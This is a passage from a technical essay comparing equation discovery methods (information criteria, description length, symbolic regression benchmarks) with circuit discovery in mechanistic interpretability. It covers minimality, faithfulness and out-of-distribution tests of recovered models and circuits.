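Having more than one answer is harmless if they all predict the same result for every possible experiment. *Marrying Causal Representation Learning with Dynamical Systems for Science* (Yao, Muller and Locatello, 2024) gives the example $\dot x = ab\,x$. No data can distinguish $a = 2$, $b = 3$ from $a = 1$, $b = 6$, but the difference doesn't matter because both give $\dot x = 6x$. Replacing $ab$ with a single parameter $c$ makes the model identifiable. Changing the coordinates of a state-space model is harmless for the same reason.

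Having several answers that pass the same test is harmful if they predict different results for an experiment the test left out. The two spring laws make different predictions for larger oscillations. Likewise, when heads A and B can each copy the right name, the equally faithful circuits "A alone", "B alone" and "both" predict different effects of ablating A. Méloux and colleagues note that a pragmatist may not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the network well enough. That is reasonable as long as the tests include the kind of control the user has in mind.

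When several models fit the evidence equally well, a researcher can report the whole set, called the equivalence class. A useful report includes what the models have in common, where they differ and which experiment would separate them. For the variable $z$, whose equation could be $3u$ or $2w$, the class is $\dot z = au + bw$ with $2a + 3b = 6$. The data determine the combination $2a + 3b$ but neither coefficient, and a run with a different ratio of $u$ to $w$ would determine both. For the two heads, the researcher would report that the network needs at least one of A and B. This is more informative than any of the three circuits, because it shows that either head can back up the other.

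Nobody can list every member of the class for a large network. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their experiments. Keeping only what all the circuits share would be a mistake. The connections common to every condition recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. The circuits "A alone" and "B alone" share no heads.

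Mahale proposes reporting agreement as a number. The analyst lists the defensible settings in advance, fixes a rule for turning circuits into claims, and publishes the share of settings that lead to the most common claim. In the IOI study this share was 41%, well below the 80% required by even the most lenient standard Mahale considered. The share would be more informative if the analyst first discarded circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour. Even then, a high share would not prove the claim, because all the settings might have the same flaw, just as repeated searches for an equation can all use the same badly estimated derivatives.

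## Does a simpler model explain more?

When several equations or circuits fit the evidence about equally well, researchers usually choose the simplest. They do this partly for statistical reasons, since extra terms tend to fit noise and a shorter equation often predicts better. Many researchers also expect a short equation or a small circuit to explain more, but the statistical argument doesn't support that expectation.

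### Penalties for extra terms

Statisticians often choose between models with an information criterion, which adds a penalty for every fitted parameter to a measure of the error. The best known are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For normally distributed errors, Chung, Zacharia and Guan (2026), in *An information-based model selection criterion for data-driven model discovery*, write them as

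$$\text{AIC} = n\ln\hat\epsilon + 2k, \qquad \text{BIC} = n\ln\hat\epsilon + k\ln n$$

where $n$ is the number of readings, $\hat\epsilon$ the mean squared error and $k$ the number of fitted parameters. The model with the lower score wins.

Suppose an experimenter takes 100 readings of the cooling tea and fits two formulas. One has the form of the true law, with three constants. The other adds a false term, $dt$, which reduces the error by 3%.

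| Formula for $T$ | $k$ | Mean squared error | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + be^{-ct}$ | 3 | 0.0400 | −315.9 | −308.1 |
| $a + be^{-ct} + dt$ | 4 | 0.0388 | −316.9 | −306.5 |

The false term improves the fit by 3.0 points. The penalty for adding it is 2 points under AIC and $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ under BIC, so AIC selects the longer formula and BIC selects the true law.

*Data-Driven Equation Discovery for Nonlinear Liquid Film Flows* (2026) follows the statisticians Burnham and Anderson in distinguishing AIC, which is meant to find the model that predicts best, from BIC, which is meant to find the true model. BIC does this more reliably as data accumulate, provided that the true model is one of the candidates. The study uses AIC because the true equation may not be in the library. An earlier paper, *Model selection for dynamical systems via sparse regression and information criteria*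 (2017), uses either criterion to rank SINDy's models near the Pareto front.

AIC and BIC differ most in how often a term with no real effect passes. By a standard approximation, such a term has about a 16% chance of passing AIC, regardless of the number of readings. Its chance of passing BIC is about 3% with 100 readings and 0.2% with 10,000. In a library with 50 such terms, all uncorrelated, about eight would pass AIC. But a weak, real effect also needs less evidence to pass AIC, which helps with prediction.

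These figures assume independent errors, and sparse regression often violates that assumption. Chung and colleagues tested AIC, BIC and four other criteria on simulated systems, including Lorenz's, and found that all of them regularly kept false terms. This seems more likely to result from how they prepared the data than from the criteria's penalties. They smoothed the measurements and then integrated them over a sliding window, which makes neighbouring errors similar. If smoothing also distorts the data systematically, a false term that fits the distortion gains an advantage that grows with $n$. Chung and colleagues blame the penalties because they grow slowly or not at all with $n$, while the error part of the score grows in proportion to it, and *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (2026) makes the same argument. That explanation is probably wrong,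 because the choice depends on the difference between two models' scores, and the advantage a useless term gets from fitting independent noise doesn't grow with $n$.

Their own criterion, SLIC, has a much heavier penalty:

$$\text{SLIC} = n\ln(\hat\epsilon\,k)$$

SLIC recovered the terms of the simulated systems with nearly perfect accuracy, but it also rejects weak terms that are real. In the system $y(t) = u(t-1) + 0.1\,u(t-2) + e(t)$, omitting the second term raises the error from 0.04 to 0.05. SLIC multiplies the error by the number of parameters, in which Chung and colleagues include the noise level, and selects the model with the lower score. The model without the second term scores 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 and the model with it scores 0.04 × 3 = 0.12, so SLIC omits the true term, even with a million readings. With only 1,000 readings, AIC and BIC would both include it by more than 200 points.

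### The shortest description

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, derive the penalty from probability theory instead of choosing one. They look for the formula $m$ that is most probable given the data $D$, which is also the formula with the smallest description length:

$$\mathcal{L}(m, D) = -\ln p(m) - \ln p(D \mid m)$$

You could send the tea readings to a colleague by writing out every number in full, or by sending a formula and then only the small deviations from it. In the best possible code, the formula takes $-\ln p(m)$ nats to specify, and the readings take $-\ln p(D \mid m)$ nats to send to someone who already has the formula. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) A complicated formula may shorten the message about the readings, but it needs a longer message to specify.

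The quantity $p(D \mid m)$ is the likelihood averaged over all plausible values of the formula's constants. A formula with many constants may fit well at one setting and badly at most others, which lowers the average. For large samples, $-\ln p(D \mid m)$ is approximately half the BIC, so BIC's penalty comes from uncertainty about the constants.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo base $p(m)$ on how often each operation appears in a collection of existing formulas. In the tea example, the true law's lead of 1.56 points in BIC corresponds to 0.78 nats. If the longer formula were also 20 times less probable before seeing the data, this would add $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats. The total lead would then be 3.8 nats, or odds of about 44 to 1 in favour of the true law.

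Guimerà and Sales-Pardo compared their Bayesian program with PySR on data consisting of the constant 31 plus noise. Across 12 combinations of sample size and noise level, their program identified the constant every time, and PySR, with its default settings, never did. PySR's scoring rule can't select a constant, because there is no simpler formula for it to improve on. The fault is in how PySR chooses from the Pareto front, not in its search. When the data followed a straight line, PySR succeeded at low noise but chose overcomplicated formulas at high noise. The Bayesian program sometimes chose too simple a formula at high noise, but that formula predicted almost as well as the true one.

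According to Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, no other method can do better on average. This holds if the laws scientists are looking for use each operation as often as the existing formulas do, which nobody can check. Even if they don't, the method converges on the true law as data accumulate, because the influence of $p(m)$ fades. With a finite sample, a trivial model has a shorter description than the true law once the noise exceeds a certain level, and no algorithm can then recover the law from the data alone. Close to that level, several very different formulas have almost the same description length, which Guimerà and Sales-Pardo consider the normal situation with real data.

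All three criteria select the same formula when it fits far better than the others. They differ on weak terms. Adding such a term takes fairly little evidence under AIC and more under BIC, while description length also depends on how unusual the term's operations are.

### How small is a minimal circuit?

Circuit researchers usually measure simplicity by counting components or connections, but even then "minimal" can mean several things. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines four grades of minimality, which apply to any test of whether a circuit is faithful.

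They illustrate the grades with a toy network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Its six components compute

$$v_1 = x_2, \qquad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \qquad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad v_6 = 0$$

where $\oplus$ means XOR. The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, as do $v_4$ and $v_5$, so the output is always $x_2$.

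| Grade | What a faithful circuit must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | It has at least one part whose removal breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of parts breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | $v_1$ |

In the circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$, $v_1$ alone gives the right answer, but removing any single part makes the circuit fail. Without $v_1$, the other two cancel and the output is always 0. Without just $v_2$ or just $v_3$, the output is wrong whenever $x_1$ is 1. A search that starts from the whole network and deletes one component at a time does even worse, because it deletes $v_6$ and then can't delete any of the remaining five. The same thing could happen in a transformer if one head raised a logit by 2 and another lowered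 it by 2.

The smallest circuit is not always the most useful. Although $v_1$ alone gives the right output, deleting $v_2$ from the full network changes the output to $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Someone planning to edit the network would need to know about the parts that cancel.

Deleting parts one at a time does lead to a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The toy network fails this condition, because $v_1$ is faithful and $v_1, v_2$ is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that a sufficiently strict test is monotonic. Their test requires the circuit's output to stay close to the network's for every input in a continuous region, and for every replacement signal that inputs from the same region or a larger one could produce. (The proof also assumes that any mixture of these replacement signals is itself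 a possible set of signals.)

No one can try every input in a continuous region, so Hadad and colleagues connect a copy of the circuit to the network and run a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on how far the two outputs can differ. They did this for small networks that process images, including handwritten digits, everyday objects and traffic signs. The parts were single neurons in the digit network and, in the others, convolutional filters, which detect the same local pattern anywhere in an image.

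They first examined changes to the input alone, finding 100 circuits per network with each method. Of the circuits chosen by testing sample inputs, only 9.5% to 46.5% stayed faithful throughout the region, depending on the network. All the verified circuits did, and were only slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6 for digits. Verification increased the average search time from less than a second to between 3 and 50 minutes.

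Hadad and colleagues also proved that some of their circuits were as small as possible. They looked for sets of parts such that every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each set. No faithful circuit can be smaller than the smallest collection that includes a part from every set, and these circuits were exactly that size.

These guarantees are much stronger than those from faithfulness scores, but they cover small changes to particular images, not new kinds of images. The methods are also far from scaling to language models. Guaranteeing even local minimality can take a number of checks proportional to the square of the number of parts, or about a billion checks for the 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small.

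### A checklist for minimal circuits

Most claims about larger networks must therefore rely on weaker evidence. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the field develop shared standards for checking such claims. The proposal was partly prompted by two studies that gave contradictory explanations of how the same kind of network does a mathematical task. A third study later found that both were partly right.

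One of their examples is a checklist for written claims about minimal circuits. A language model reads the explanation and marks whether it gives evidence on each of ten points:

- a claim that the circuit is minimal or sparse
- evidence that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour
- evidence that it is necessary
- a small number of parts
- tests on held-out or shifted data
- examples that the researchers did not select for being favourable
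- interventions such as ablation
- comparisons with a null baseline, such as a randomised network
- repetition with different random seeds
- different choices where pruning reaches a tie

A sample explanation of an IOI circuit passed the first eight and failed the last two. Ties matter when two heads can each perform the same function, because the order of deletion then determines which one stays in the circuit.

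The checklist helps find missing evidence, but it doesn't test the quality of the evidence provided. A language model that only reads the write-up would probably accept a badly designed ablation. Lan and colleagues warn against treating such guidelines as proof that a study is correct. The checklist also has no item on whether the account of what each part does is short or correct.

### A few parts can need a long explanation

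Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish the number of entities in an explanation from the length of its description. They note that a simple count treats very complicated entities and very simple ones alike. One sentence can explain the two heads that find an earlier "Ada" and copy "Okafor". A circuit with a single MLP layer has fewer parts, but if that layer stores the capitals of 190 countries, its explanation may need 190 entries.

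The same issue arises with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Suppose a dictionary of 1,000 features includes "red" and "car". Specifying both takes about 20 bits, 10 for each. A dictionary with a separate feature for each of the million possible pairs needs only one feature, "red car", but specifying it also takes about 20 bits, so halving the number of active features doesn't shorten the description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging autoencoders by description length instead of sparsity prevents this kind of unwanted feature splitting.

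For circuits, they favour a method called compact proofs, which measures how much an explanation helps prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy. Running the network on every possible input is a valid proof but a very long one. A good explanation covers many inputs at once, so the proof takes less computation. The method therefore takes into account how simple the parts' behaviour is, as well as how many parts there are. Nobody yet knows how to make it work on much larger models.

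A very short description may explain nothing. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a zip file compresses the original data but is not obviously easier to understand than the data.

### Sparse equations that explain little

Equation discovery has the same difficulty. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, tabulate 16 works on equation discovery and symbolic regression, including those that introduced SINDy and PySR. By their reading, all 16 treat an equation as interpretable if it is sparse. Eight also associate interpretability with seeing from the equation how the system will behave, and only two associate it with physical mechanism. The classification involves some guesswork, because many of the works never define interpretability.

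Rowan and Doostan test the idea with a thought experiment. An engineer pushes on the free end of a beam, records how far it moves and uses sparse regression to obtain

$$u = \lambda_1 F - \lambda_2 F^2$$

where $F$ is the force, $u$ is the displacement and both coefficients are positive. An engineer would recognise the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the beam becoming stiffer as it bends further. The engineer would also distrust the equation at large forces. With $\lambda_1 = 2$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, the displacement peaks at $F = 10$ and returns to zero at $F = 20$, which is absurd for a beam.

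All of this understanding comes from knowing about beams. Suppose instead that $F$ is the number of hours a student studies and $u$ is their exam result relative to the average. The equation is just as sparse, but its two terms no longer suggest a mechanism. We can't tell whether the decline is an artefact, since exhausted students might really do worse.

The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Scientists knew it for decades before they could explain it by the motion of molecules. The law was short and accurate, but its form did not reveal the molecules.

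A long equation can also be easier to interpret than a short one. Rowan and Doostan cite a long formula of logarithms and exponentials whose physical meaning is still clear, because it gives the energy an elastic material stores at each deformation. They contrast it with a hypothetical equation for a substance carried by a fluid, which is much shorter but contains the term $|\partial c/\partial x|\,c$, where $c$ is the concentration. No known process corresponds to this term.

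They therefore define a model as interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical component of a model derived that way. As they acknowledge, this means a newly discovered basic principle is not interpretable. The definition doesn't transfer well to neural networks, because everything a network does follows from its parameters, so a derivation is always available.

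### Matching the parts of the system

The philosophers of science Carl Craver and David Kaplan offer a test that transfers better. They argue that a model explains a phenomenon when its variables correspond to parts or activities of the system, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. One of their examples is a compact equation for how people move both index fingers in rhythm. It predicts that fingers moving in opposite phase will suddenly fall into step as they speed up. But its variables don't represent parts of the nervous system, so Craver and Kaplan regard it as a description of the behaviour, not an explanation. By the same standard, the theory of moving molecules explains the gas behaviour that $PV = nRT$ only describes.

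Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a similar view for neural networks. They count an explanation as valid in mechanistic interpretability if it has four properties:

- It concerns the network itself, not the software around it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It gives a step-by-step causal account without gaps.
- It makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness, which circuit scores measure, requires only that the explanation and the network give the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness requires the explanation's intermediate values to match the network's activations at each layer.

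Suppose a network computes $x - 1$ and $x + 1$, then multiplies them. Symbolic regression on its outputs would probably return $x^2 - 1$, which is shorter than $(x-1)(x+1)$. The two formulas are symbolically equivalent, so a benchmark would count this as an exact recovery, and no test of the outputs could distinguish them. But for $x = 3$, the network's intermediate values are 2 and 4, while the shorter formula implies an intermediate value of 9. A researcher who relied on the shorter formula to edit the calculation would look for $x^2$, which the network never computes.

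This standard still leaves room for error. The places where a network stores 2 and 4 aren't labeled, so the researcher has to choose how to read values from the activations, and a flexible enough method could make almost any explanation match. Lan and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2025 that raises this concern about causal abstraction, a formal framework for matching explanations to networks. Preferring the simplest match doesn't always narrow the candidates to one explanation, and sparsity failed to do so even for Méloux and colleagues' small XOR networks.

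### What simplicity is good for

Simplicity is still necessary. If it didn't matter, we could settle for a complete record of a network's computation on each input, which exists for every network and matches its parts perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the straightforward explanation. They rate it highly for accuracy and causal detail but reject it as a good explanation because it compresses nothing, treats every input separately and offers no new predictions.

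A preference for simple models also protects researchers from formulas that fit the data by chance. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo note that complicated formulas exponentially outnumber simple ones. If each extra operation multiplied the number of formulas by ten, there would be a million times as many with eight operations as with two. Treating them all as equally plausible would mean strongly favoring a complicated law before seeing any data.

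Rowan and Doostan also defend sparse equations on the grounds that someone may later derive them from physical principles. Kepler could not explain his laws of planetary motion, but they were simple enough for Newton to derive about 70 years later, which helped confirm Newton's theory. Such a derivation is very unlikely to end in a neural network with thousands of fitted weights. Rowan and Doostan doubt that this benefit extends to purely empirical relations, such as how a particular material responds to stretching.

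Interpretability lacks the long record of success that supports a preference for simplicity in physics. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the field depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Lan and colleagues warn researchers about a bias towards elegant algorithms, because a crude rule is often accurate enough. For example, a network learning to add numbers could add each pair of digits separately, which gives the right digit whenever there is no carry from the previous column. Training can reinforce this partial rule before the network can handle carries, and other rules may then develop for the remaining cases. The shortest account of the finished network's answers would be that it adds numbers, which is true but leaves out the separate rules and the cases where each one fails.

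## Does the recovered model hold outside the data it was fitted to?

A network that adds each pair of digits separately gives the same answers as one that carries, except when a sum needs a carry, as 17 + 25 does. Researchers use out-of-distribution tests to check for such differences, with inputs or conditions unlike those used to produce the model. They have clear ways to do this for equations, but they don't always agree on what counts as passing for circuits.

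### Four tests for an equation

Suppose several experimenters have modelled tea cooling in a room at 20 °C and now try to predict something new.

| Test | For the tea | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Longer horizon | Predict the temperature after two hours | $T = 76.2e^{-0.028t}$, which gives 3 °C instead of 20 °C |
| New starting point | Predict a cup that starts at 5 °C | $dT/dt = -0.25 - 0.0005\,T^2$, in which the cold cup gets colder |
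| New parameter value | Move to a room at 10 °C | $dT/dt = 1 - 0.05\,T$, which still settles at 20 °C |
| New forcing | Put the cup on a hotplate | Any model with no term for the added heat |

A longer horizon is a weak test if the system keeps revisiting the same states, as a mass on a frictionless spring does. The failure in the colder room differs from the two above it because $1 - 0.05\,T$ is correct for the original room. Only its constant term has to change for the colder room, from 1 to 0.5. For the hotplate, the experimenter needs some data from heated tea to learn how much each watt warms it, but the cooling term should stay the same.

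A failed long-range forecast is no evidence against a recovered equation when the system is chaotic, so chaotic systems need a different comparison. In the Lorenz system, a small error grows on average by a factor of about $e^{0.9t}$, so an error of 0.001 in the starting point reaches about 8 after ten time units, nearly as large as the typical swings in $x$. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately delays this by less than eight time units.

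Researchers instead compare short forecasts and long-run statistics. A Lorenz trajectory settles onto an attractor, a bounded set of states that it keeps moving through. A good model should visit the same regions about as often as the original system does, with the same average $z$ of about 23.5. Matching these statistics isn't enough to identify the equation, because doubling all seven coefficients gives a system that visits the same states in the same proportions, but twice as fast. The comparison should therefore include a quantity that depends on time, such as how quickly errors grow.

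### Physics formulas far from their data

A formula that gives an output directly from its inputs has no trajectory to extend, so it is tested on inputs outside the training range instead. *Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, 2026) shifts every variable's range upwards by $k$ times its width. A variable that ran from 1 to 5 in training runs from 5 to 9 at $k = 1$, and from 513 to 517 at $k = 128$. If the true formula is undefined that far out, the variable moves only as far as the formula stays defined. A program passes at a given $k$ if its formula has an $R^2$ of at least 0.99 on 10,000 noise-free points.

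They used this test on their own transformer, which reads data points and writes a formula in about 11 seconds, and on several rivals. One rival, TPSR, guides the older E2E transformer with a search that rewards close fits. On 99 physics formulas from SRBench, TPSR had the highest pass rate within the training range, 97%, but it did much worse further out:

| Share passed at $k = 128$, without noise | SRBench | Rewritten laws from LLM-SRBench |
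|---|---|---|
| TPSR with E2E | 38% | 10% |
| The new transformer | 57% | 45% |
| PySR, one minute | 62% | 33% |
| PySR, 30 minutes | 78% | 54% |

With 10% noise in the SRBench training data, TPSR still passed 90% of the time within the training range but less than 5% of the time at $k = 128$. PySR, given 30 minutes, passed 51% of the time at $k = 128$. Accuracy near the training data is therefore a poor guide to which program extrapolates best.

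Surplus constants are one likely cause. E2E was trained on formulas with adjustable constants in many places, so that $\sin(v)$ became $c_0 + \sin(c_1 + c_2 v)$. Suppose the true formula is $\sin(x)$ and the program returns $\sin(1.001x)$. Between 1 and 5 the two differ by at most 0.005, but near 515 they are about half a radian out of phase. Wang and colleagues left out these extra constants and simplified each training formula to a short standard form. They trained four smaller transformers to separate the effects of these two choices, and the one that used both extrapolated best on both benchmarks.

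But the transformer has a training range too. LLM-SRBench also contains 129 problems with invented terms. Some have inputs, such as temperatures from 273 to 543, that are far from the near-zero values the transformer trained on. The transformer passed 17% of the 129 problems on the benchmark's in-distribution inputs and 6% on its out-of-distribution inputs. Rescaling the inputs raised these rates to 57% and 19%, well below the 99% and 70% that PySR reached in 30 minutes.

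PySR's 70% doesn't mean that it found 70% of the laws. In the SAGE-Fit experiments, PySR with its usual optimiser and the same time limit recovered the structure of only about five of the 129. The two studies may have set up PySR differently, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap. A model can reach an $R^2$ of 0.99 with wrong terms, and testing it on larger inputs mostly checks the term that grows fastest. Such a test would never reveal that a model had left the logarithm out of $x^2 + \log x$. ERBench prefers recovery to accuracy because of errors like this. Conversely, if the true law is $\sin(x)$, a model of $\sin(1.001x)$ has the right structure but fails the test when the inputs are large enough.

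### The network sets the standard for a circuit

New measurements of nature can show that an equation is wrong, but we check a circuit against the network it describes. On unfamiliar inputs, the circuit should give the same outputs as the network, including its mistakes. If a network answers 17 + 25 with 32, its circuit should also give 32. A circuit that gives the correct answer, 42, misdescribes the network, just as the true law of gravity can misdescribe a transformer that predicts orbits.

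Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found that a simplified model can do worse or better than the original network on new data. They trained two-layer transformers to match brackets nested up to ten deep, then simplified the second layer's attention head. When they kept as few as four dimensions of the vectors that determine where the head attends, nearly all predictions stayed the same on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the compressed version often disagreed with the original network, which was still almost perfect. Another simplification made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position. This version matched the network on new patterns, but slightly outperformed it on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where the network got about 75% right, so relying on this version would lead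 to overestimating how well the network handles deep nesting.

Some studies of circuits nevertheless treat higher accuracy as success. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of an image classifier that recognise each of 100 classes. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, their circuits were 94% accurate and the full network 7%. The circuits therefore describe the network's behaviour very poorly, since they are usually right where it is wrong. The test is also easy to pass, because each circuit is tested only on pictures of its own class. A crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100%.

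Their method does solve another problem, which is that small changes to the examples can change the circuit. It repeats the search 1,000 times, deleting each example with a probability of 60% each time, and keeps only the parts that the search selects more than 95% of the time. With these settings, it guarantees with 99.9% confidence that adding, removing or replacing any one example won't change the decision to keep a part. The guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of images.

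We can test an explanation outside its original data in three increasingly demanding ways. We can check whether the circuit stays faithful on new inputs, whether the explanation predicts when the network will fail, and whether it predicts the effect of an intervention nobody has tried.

### Staying faithful on new inputs

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests the faithfulness of circuits across 32 variants of four tasks. It compares pairs of variants that differ in one aspect of the prompts, such as the word order or the number of people. One variant of the IOI task, for example, replaces Mary and John with "Person X" and "Person Y". The study finds a separate circuit for each variant, containing 5% of the network's connections, and tests it on the other variant in the pair. It makes 136 such comparisons in GPT-2 small and two models with seven and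 eight billion parameters.

For a circuit $C_i$ from variant $i$, the shortfall on the prompts $D_j$ of variant $j$ is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where $f$ is faithfulness. This compares the borrowed circuit with the variant's own circuit on the same prompts. To see how much of a shortfall could be chance, the study drew two random samples, with replacement, from a variant's 200 test prompts and scored the same circuit on both. It did this 2,000 times and took the difference that 95% of the repetitions stayed within as the noise floor. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, and the highest was 21.9. A transfer fails if its shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors.

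Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for seven. The clearest success was in completing a repeated sequence, such as predicting "Okafor" after a second "Ada". There, circuits transferred both ways for all nine pairs of variants, although the variants differed only in how many earlier tokens the model had to match. The results were much worse when a prompt listed eight objects in eight boxes and asked what one box contained. In one model, the circuit for the first object scored 0.93 on questions about that object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

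Transfer between names and letters failed in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 56% on letters, compared with 83% for the letters' own circuit. The circuit for letters scored 60% on names, compared with 73% for the names' own circuit. The noise floor for this pair was 4.0 points, so the choice of test prompts is unlikely to explain these differences.

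Some of the other failures are less convincing. In one of the seven pairs, the shortfall was 5.9 points against a noise floor of 5.3. This is weak evidence because the floor doesn't include the variation from repeating the search, and circuits found on two halves of the same variant's data shared only 58% of the connections that appeared in either. In another pair, the borrowed circuit scored 96% and the variant's own circuit 108%. The study counts this as a failed transfer because it treats a higher score as better, but the borrowed circuit was closer to the network's 100%.

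An average can also hide prompts on which a circuit does very badly. To find such prompts, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, paired 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts and measured the KL divergence between circuit and network for each of the million pairs. The Greater-Than circuit matched the network most closely, with a mean divergence of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the network's. The IOI circuit had a mean of 5.15 and a maximum of 14.64, and its worst cases often involved giving someone a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the network outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

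The IOI circuit's mean divergence, 5.15, is already very high. If the network were certain of a name, the circuit would be giving that name a probability of about 0.6%. Part of the reason may be that the replacement prompts changed the objects and places as well as the names, while the original datasets changed only the names. This was a harsher ablation, so some of the failures may reflect the replaced signals more than missing parts of the circuit.

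### Predicting when the network will fail

Even if a circuit could reproduce all of a network's mistakes, we may not know in advance which inputs cause them. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used an explanation to predict individual mistakes. In the IOI task, the network has to determine whether the right name came first or second. They located the part of the activations that holds this information. To test an unfamiliar prompt, they copied the value of that part from it into several familiar prompts that the network answers correctly. If the network then chose the name in the position that was right for the unfamiliar prompt, it had probably determined that position correctly, so they predicted a right answer. Otherwise they predicted a mistake.

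One test used a language model with eight billion parameters, whose accuracy fell from 98% to 83% when the names in the prompts were changed to another language. On these prompts, the method ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 99.7% of the time. The model's own confidence did so about 77% of the time, down from about 94% on familiar prompts, and a probe trained to recognise mistakes from the last token's activations did so 61% of the time. Across ten kinds of unfamiliar prompts from five tasks, the method did best on eight. It needs a good explanation of the mechanism to start with. Its lead over confidence was small (81% against 77%) on multiple-choice questions from many subjects with an added distraction, where researchers know little about the mechanism.

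In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) predicts more broadly that a network will have trouble if it uses different circuits for inputs it should treat alike. Sun gave a model with two billion parameters addition problems in which each number had one to eight digits, which makes 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun ranked the model's connections by how much they mattered. Sun treated two combinations as using equivalent circuits if their rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6.

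The combinations formed roughly five families. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different family from those with a longer second number, even though $a + b = b + a$. Swapping the order also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. With a cutoff of 0.4 there is only one family, and with a cutoff near 1 every combination is separate. But mapping the circuits without a cutoff showed similar groups.

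A model can have unstable circuits without failing. In another experiment, Sun tested a model on logical expressions. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not", "True" and "False" can't change its value, but the model used different circuits when parentheses were added, and its accuracy fell by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the value, and the model again used different circuits, but its accuracy was much steadier. A researcher therefore has to know which inputs the model should process in the same way before using a difference in circuits to predict a failure.

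Comparing circuits can also predict which of several networks will perform best on new data. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 image classifiers on objects in four visual styles. The paper's score is high if a network uses similar circuits for the same object in different styles and different circuits for different objects. The score's rank correlation with accuracy on an unfamiliar style was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for CKA, a standard method that compares activations. The score helps someone choose a network but, unlike the method of Huang and colleagues, doesn't indicate which individual answers to distrust.

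### Predicting an untried intervention

If a circuit is specific to a task, ablating it should hurt performance on that task more than ablating another task's circuit would. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests this on six tasks in five language models. The searches that found the circuits had not ablated whole circuits, so each of these ablations was a new intervention.

Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers were not very task-specific. For circuits found with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. With a second search method, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits overlapped heavily, mostly because they shared MLP layers. Ablating the IOI circuit would probably impair addition too.

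Circuits made of individual MLP neurons passed the test, since ablating a task's own circuit harmed that task far more than ablating another task's circuit did. But of the neurons the search selected for any one prompt, a median of only about 4% recurred in at least half of the task's prompts. The circuits can be used to predict which task an ablation will harm, though they leave out most of the neurons that seem to matter on a particular prompt.

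This prediction covers only which task suffers more. A harder test would be to predict the network's new answers before ablating a combination of parts that nobody has ablated together. That is closer to predicting the tea's temperature on a hotplate, and it would reveal a backup head missing from the recovered model.

An explanation that predicts the effects of interventions well may still predict mistakes poorly, so researchers should test both. Huang and colleagues found that swapping some early-layer activations changed the output as their explanation predicted, but the same activations barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They suggest that the network computes these values easily, whether or not it then makes a mistake.

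### Has the network switched mechanisms?

A researcher whose circuit fails on new inputs may reply that the network uses a different mechanism for those inputs. The failure would then limit where the explanation applies without making it false, just as $1 - 0.05\,T$ remains true of the original room. Networks do seem to switch mechanisms in this way, and it would be unreasonable to reject a circuit for names just because it doesn't explain letters.

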